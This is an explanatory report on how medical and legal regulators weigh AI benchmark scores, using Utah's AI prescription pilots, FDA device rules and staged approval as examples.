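Regulators do accept benchmark scores as evidence for narrower claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, often clears software that reads scans because of its results on a fixed set of past scans with known diagnoses. That set is a benchmark by McKinney and colleagues' definition. The results count because they measure the task the software is sold to do. A licensing exam score is at best indirect evidence about a system that renews prescriptions, because answering exam questions is a different task.

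Under the EU's AI Act, a high benchmark score can add to a developer's obligations. The European Commission can consider benchmark scores when it decides whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", and developers of such models have extra duties.

### Intended use

The evidence a company must provide depends mainly on its product's intended use (the purpose, users and setting the company declares). Under US law, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device. The FDA infers this intent from labels, advertisements and other signs of what the company is offering. A general chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for medical purposes usually falls outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

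Congress also exempted some software made for clinicians. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which sets four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't make the decision itself.
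- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. (Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) gives the full wording.)

A product that meets all four criteria is not subject to the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its maker doesn't have to send the agency exam scores, trial results or anything else.

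The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. It previously expected software to give a list of options, but it now tolerates a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't ask for public comment first and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

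The fourth condition assumes that clinicians can tell good advice from bad if they see the reasons for it. In the Nigerian study, health workers did this only slightly better than chance. They had less training than doctors, but the exemption covers health professionals in general.

The exemption doesn't extend to patients. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, decision support aimed at patients and caregivers generally counts as a device. The same model can therefore face very different rules:

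| Product built on the model | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Not a device |
| Tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors and shows its reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| The same tool, sold to patients | Device |
| Tool that reads X-rays | Device |

The model would have the same MedQA score in every row. A company's advertising can matter more than that score. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that claims suggesting clinical decision-making can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

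The difference between the first and third rows is odd, because a company that builds a chatbot for patients and describes its purpose honestly has to produce evidence, while a company whose general chatbot gives the same patients the same advice may not have to. Bean and colleagues' trial used general models and found that people did no better with them than with a search engine.

### Evidence before and after sale

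Once a product counts as a device, the three regulators ask for broadly similar things:

| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA) | For most moderate-risk devices, evidence that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. For new kinds of device and the riskiest ones, more direct evidence, often from clinical studies | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. A new clearance for major changes, unless the FDA has already agreed to a plan for them |
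| European Union | A clinical evaluation. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent body checks it | Continuous collection of safety and performance data, with reports of serious incidents |
| Britain (MHRA) | A clinical evaluation. For much software, the company itself declares that the product meets the rules | Active collection of safety data and, since June 2025, reports of serious incidents within 15 days at most |

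Under EU guidance, a company's clinical evaluation of its software has to show that the output is connected to the medical condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the output is useful for the intended patients and users. A licensing exam is mostly relevant to the second requirement. The FDA issued similar guidance in 2017 but withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Companies still have a legal duty to prove that their software works, but they no longer have that guidance on how to do so.

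The AI Act adds duties for medical devices that need an independent check, including risk management, human oversight and a stated level of accuracy. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy, so tests may gain a larger official role in Europe. The device duties were to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

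In 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer builds, adapts or advertises it for a medical purpose. A general model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be one. NHS England has since told hospitals that AI scribes probably count as devices if they use generative AI to summarise visits. The MHRA also runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, where it works with companies, including makers of note-taking software, to find out what evidence their products need.

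Few language models have been through any of these processes. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,016 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that none used a language model as of 2024. The German product Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical sources, received its European certificate in 2025. EU law requires companies to publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Prof. Valmed is one class lower, so outsiders can't check whether exam scores were in its file.

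The FDA had fuller evidence for an older device, IDx-DR, which it authorised in 2018. IDx-DR isn't a language model. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with little experience of eye photography operated the camera, so the trial tested whether they could take usable photographs as well as whether the software could read them. The system correctly identified about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who didn't.

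### Prescription renewals in Utah

Some AI systems would break state licensing laws if used as their makers intend. Utah has a regulatory sandbox for such systems. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

Doctronic was the first company to prescribe this way. It signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. The system checks a national prescription database, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug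 or change a dose. The 191 drugs it can renew include blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, but no controlled substances.

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), uses a study of 500 urgent-care video visits as its main evidence of accuracy and doesn't rely on an exam score. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Doctronic's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the two diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's work in 36.1% of visits.

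These visits are much closer to medical practice than MedQA is, but they don't test what the system has to do when renewing prescriptions. A clinician has already made the diagnosis when a patient asks for a renewal. The system has to identify the occasional patient who shouldn't get one, perhaps because a new drug interacts with the old one or a blood test is overdue. The treatment figure is also hard to interpret. If 496 treatment plans matched but only 405 diagnoses did, then the plans matched in at least 91 visits where the diagnoses differed. Either those diagnoses were close or the standard for a match was generous.

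In addition to the study, the state relied on physician reviews and monthly reports. Physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it went to the pharmacy. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report to the state each month how many renewals were approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with those decisions, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

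The protocol names the measures but sets no pass marks, so a system moves to the next stage after a set number of patients rather than at a set level of agreement with physicians. Agreement can also be misleading when unsafe requests are rare. If physicians would refuse 10 of the first 250 requests, a system that approved everything would still agree with them 96% of the time. The share of unsafe requests caught would be more informative, but ten is too few to measure it well. If the system caught eight of the ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

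In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) describes the board's argument that a renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment. The state continued the pilot. According to Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported by then posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, measured against the supervising clinicians' decisions.

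Tanner reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026, so that record describes the system and its supervisors together. Progress may have been slow because the rule being applied is stricter than the one in the agreement. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says 250 renewals must be reviewed for each class of drug, whereas the agreement refers to the first 250 patients.

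Utah plans to judge its pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals on outcomes that no exam measures. Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* lists timely refills, whether patients keep taking their medicine, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. But the protocol has no control group, so it will be hard to separate Doctronic's effect from the habits of people who choose to sign up for a renewal service.

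### Acne treatment and stricter terms

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, one each for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because Nolla Health's AI starts treatment instead of continuing it. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

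| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Weekly sample |
| Chance that an error affecting 1 in 1,000 patients occurs before full review ends | 71% | 39% |

The last row is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of patients, assuming one prescription per patient. Nolla's shorter review is more likely to miss a rare problem, but it makes sense because a mistake with an acne cream is usually less serious than one with a blood thinner.

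The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, includes no exam score or accuracy level among its general conditions. Those conditions require the company to have the necessary expertise and money, and an effective plan to monitor risks. The contract leaves the testing to a safety protocol that Nolla proposed and the state accepted. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm and provides for state-vetted outside auditors to receive patient data without names for statistical checks. Like Doctronic's agreement, it states that Utah doesn't endorse the technology.

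Utah has also started to collect evidence that doesn't come from the companies. University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). This addresses a weakness in the Doctronic application, where the company supplied the study.

A draft law that the state published on 24 November 2026 would make some of these arrangements permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that it divides clinical AI into three classes, depending on what the system does before a clinician decides:

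- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and a clinician decides what to do.
- Directive systems act before a clinician's review but follow an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

A review is meaningful only if a clinician assesses the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. It doesn't count if the clinician checks only a sample, checks afterwards, or has too many outputs or too little time to judge them. Review in the later stages of the Doctronic and Nolla pilots would therefore not qualify, and such systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement.

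Hospitals would also have to record which version of each AI tool they run, which patients it serves and who may act on its output. Even recording the version may be difficult, as Fox and colleagues found with AI scribes. Federal policy is moving toward less disclosure. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools work and perform.

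Juries also weigh evidence about AI, but only after something has gone wrong. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. With no AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but was 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital that knows its tool's error rate in use might therefore have a better defence than one that knows only the tool's exam score.

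### Lawyers and law firms

Legal regulators license people and firms, so their rules mostly bind the lawyer who uses a model. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently. They must also protect clients' information and check what they file in court. The opinion mentions no benchmark score that would excuse them from checking. It is advisory, because state courts make the binding rules.

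The opinion does recognise a small test of the tool on the work itself. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large number of contracts might first check some of the summaries against the contracts. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every other contract. The opinion doesn't specify how many to check. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. That error rate may be acceptable for a first look at a company's leases but not for finding the one contract that could stop a merger.

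In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI, a law firm built around a language model, in May 2025. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts, from sending a reminder letter to preparing documents for trial. Before authorising it, the SRA looked at how the firm would check quality, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented material. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it doesn't suggest case law because models are especially prone to inventing it.

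Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. One of the founders planned to check every output at first and later only a sample, much as in Utah's medical pilots. The SRA's announcement included no exam score or error rate. Its evidence mainly concerned the firm's procedures, which are sensible to check, but a client can't learn from them how often the letters are wrong.

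Utah's Supreme Court opened a legal sandbox in 2020 for businesses that non-lawyers own and for new kinds of service, including software. The sandbox's office assesses the risk that clients will get a wrong legal result, fail to use their rights, or buy a service they don't need. Participants then report data on their services and complaints. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021 if the firm gets a licence and appoints a lawyer to oversee compliance. The state examines the firm's owners and plans but doesn't require a test of the firm's software.

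Utah's approach measures something closer to what clients care about, but complaints are an incomplete record because clients can notice late work much more easily than poor work. For example, a tenant who misses a valid defence because a chatbot didn't mention it may never find out.

The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, so its makers have to meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight. A similar tool for a lawyer preparing the same case isn't classed as high-risk. Professional rules and the opposing side are supposed to catch the lawyer's mistakes, as they did for Sullivan & Cromwell. People without a lawyer who use a general chatbot have the least protection, because no professional is responsible for what it tells them.

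### Documenting a benchmark's assumptions

Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, which could help regulators use benchmarks without overrating them. A benchmark's designers fill in the card once, and anyone considering a particular use then notes which of its assumptions hold for that use.

Suppose a company asks a state to approve a chatbot that treats urinary infections in a rural area without a doctor. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot either sends an antibiotic prescription to the pharmacy or tells them to go to a clinic two hours away. Urinary infections are a plausible candidate for automation. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, gave them as an example of a problem routine enough for AI to diagnose safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company's only evidence is that its model scored 97% on MedQA.

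A card for MedQA, with the regulator's notes on the right, might look like this:

| Question | MedQA | The proposed service |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Exam writers | Patients, in their own words |
| Do they include all the necessary facts? | Yes | Patients may not mention a fever or a new sexual partner |
| Is it a single question or a conversation? | Single question | Conversation |
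| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The model prescribes, but the patient decides whether to make the trip to the clinic |
| What does it measure? | Correct options chosen | Whether infections clear up and serious illness is caught |

None of the benchmark's assumptions fully holds. The model would probably recognise chlamydia in the exam question about the man who had been to Cancun, but a real patient might report only that it burns when he urinates. The chatbot might then prescribe a bladder infection drug that does little for chlamydia.

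Raman and colleagues then suggest a staged evaluation. Evaluators compare the card with the planned use, collect real conversations, and measure how much the model's performance drops on them. After fixing what they can, they identify which assumptions about people's behaviour matter most and lack good evidence, and test those with behavioural studies or randomised trials. The system is ready for use once the remaining gap between its benchmark score and its performance in use is small enough.

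A small gap between a system's benchmark score and its score in use isn't quite enough, because the system could score 60% on both. Regulators also need a minimum standard for the work.

Raman and colleagues also answer the objection that all this costs too much. They argue that a few samples are enough to check a benchmark's assumptions about conversations, and they want public databases of trials and tested assumptions so that companies don't repeat each other's work. Their argument is persuasive for the early steps but less so for the last, since even the large trial in Kenya left the effect on treatment failure uncertain. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the cards improve decisions.

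### Four ways to treat the 97%

A regulator could refuse to consider benchmark scores. The antibiotic application would then contain no evidence and fail immediately. This rule is simple, gives companies no reason to train their models for an exam, and keeps the regulator from being too impressed by a score of 97%. But it discards some information, because a model that scored 50% would probably be a poor candidate, and finding that out through a longer test would be wasteful.

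Refusal can also harm patients if it leaves them waiting for a trial. Most of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). That figure doesn't show how many deaths automated renewals would prevent, but doing nothing clearly causes some harm.

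The harm from delaying approval depends on how well the system works. Suppose 1,000 people a month in the rural area have symptoms of a urinary infection, and five of them develop a serious kidney infection because they can't get care in time. If the chatbot would reduce this to two, each month of delay means three serious infections that it would have prevented. But if it would falsely reassure some patients and raise the number to nine, using it would cause four more a month. A chatbot that scores 97% on MedQA could have either effect. The shortage of care is therefore a good reason to measure performance quickly, but a weak reason to approve the system without measuring it.

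A regulator could also use the score as a screen, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend hospitals do when drawing up a shortlist. With 200 applicants and a small staff, it could set a minimum score and examine only the systems that reach it. The antibiotic chatbot would pass, but so would nearly any product built on a leading model. The minimum would mostly exclude old and small models, but it would occasionally exclude a system that would have helped patients. A company that already has good results on the actual task should therefore be able to skip the screen.

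Requiring a task-specific test would deal with more of the problem. For the antibiotic service, the most important result is how many of the patients who need a clinic the chatbot actually sends there. If the true rate is about 90%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

such patients. If 5% of people with symptoms need a clinic, the company would have to test about 2,800 people to find that many. It could save time by picking 138 serious cases from old records. But clinicians wrote those records, so the test would again assume that somebody has already asked the right questions.

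A regulator must also decide what result on a task-specific test is good enough. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a system that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. Companies also have little existing evidence to draw on. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

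The remaining option is to approve a system in stages and monitor it. McKinney and colleagues describe a hierarchy of evidence that starts with tests on past data. The next level is silent deployment, in which the system runs on current patients but nobody acts on its answers, and the highest is a randomised comparison with usual care. Staged approval lets some patients benefit earlier and can show how people respond to the system's advice, but the first patients carry the risk. Physicians who approve hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may also stop reading them closely, and checking a sample of later cases will usually miss a rare error.

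For the antibiotic chatbot, the best choice is a task-specific test followed by staged approval. The company could run the system silently at clinics with doctors until the test included about 140 patients who needed to be examined in person. The regulator would decide beforehand what share of these patients the chatbot had to identify. If it passed, remote physicians would approve each prescription in the rural area. After 300 patients without a serious error, the regulator could be reasonably confident that the serious error rate was below 1% and could then let physicians review prescriptions after they were issued.

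The state could also open the service in a few counties at a time, in random order. It probably couldn't start everywhere at once anyway, and the counties still waiting would be the control group that Doctronic's pilot lacks. People in those counties would wait longer for any benefit, but they would avoid the harm if the system turned out to be dangerous.

The 97% score on MedQA would be enough for the company to start the silent test. If the company later replaced the model with one that scored 98%, it should repeat the test, because a higher MedQA score doesn't show that the new model still sends the right patients to the clinic.
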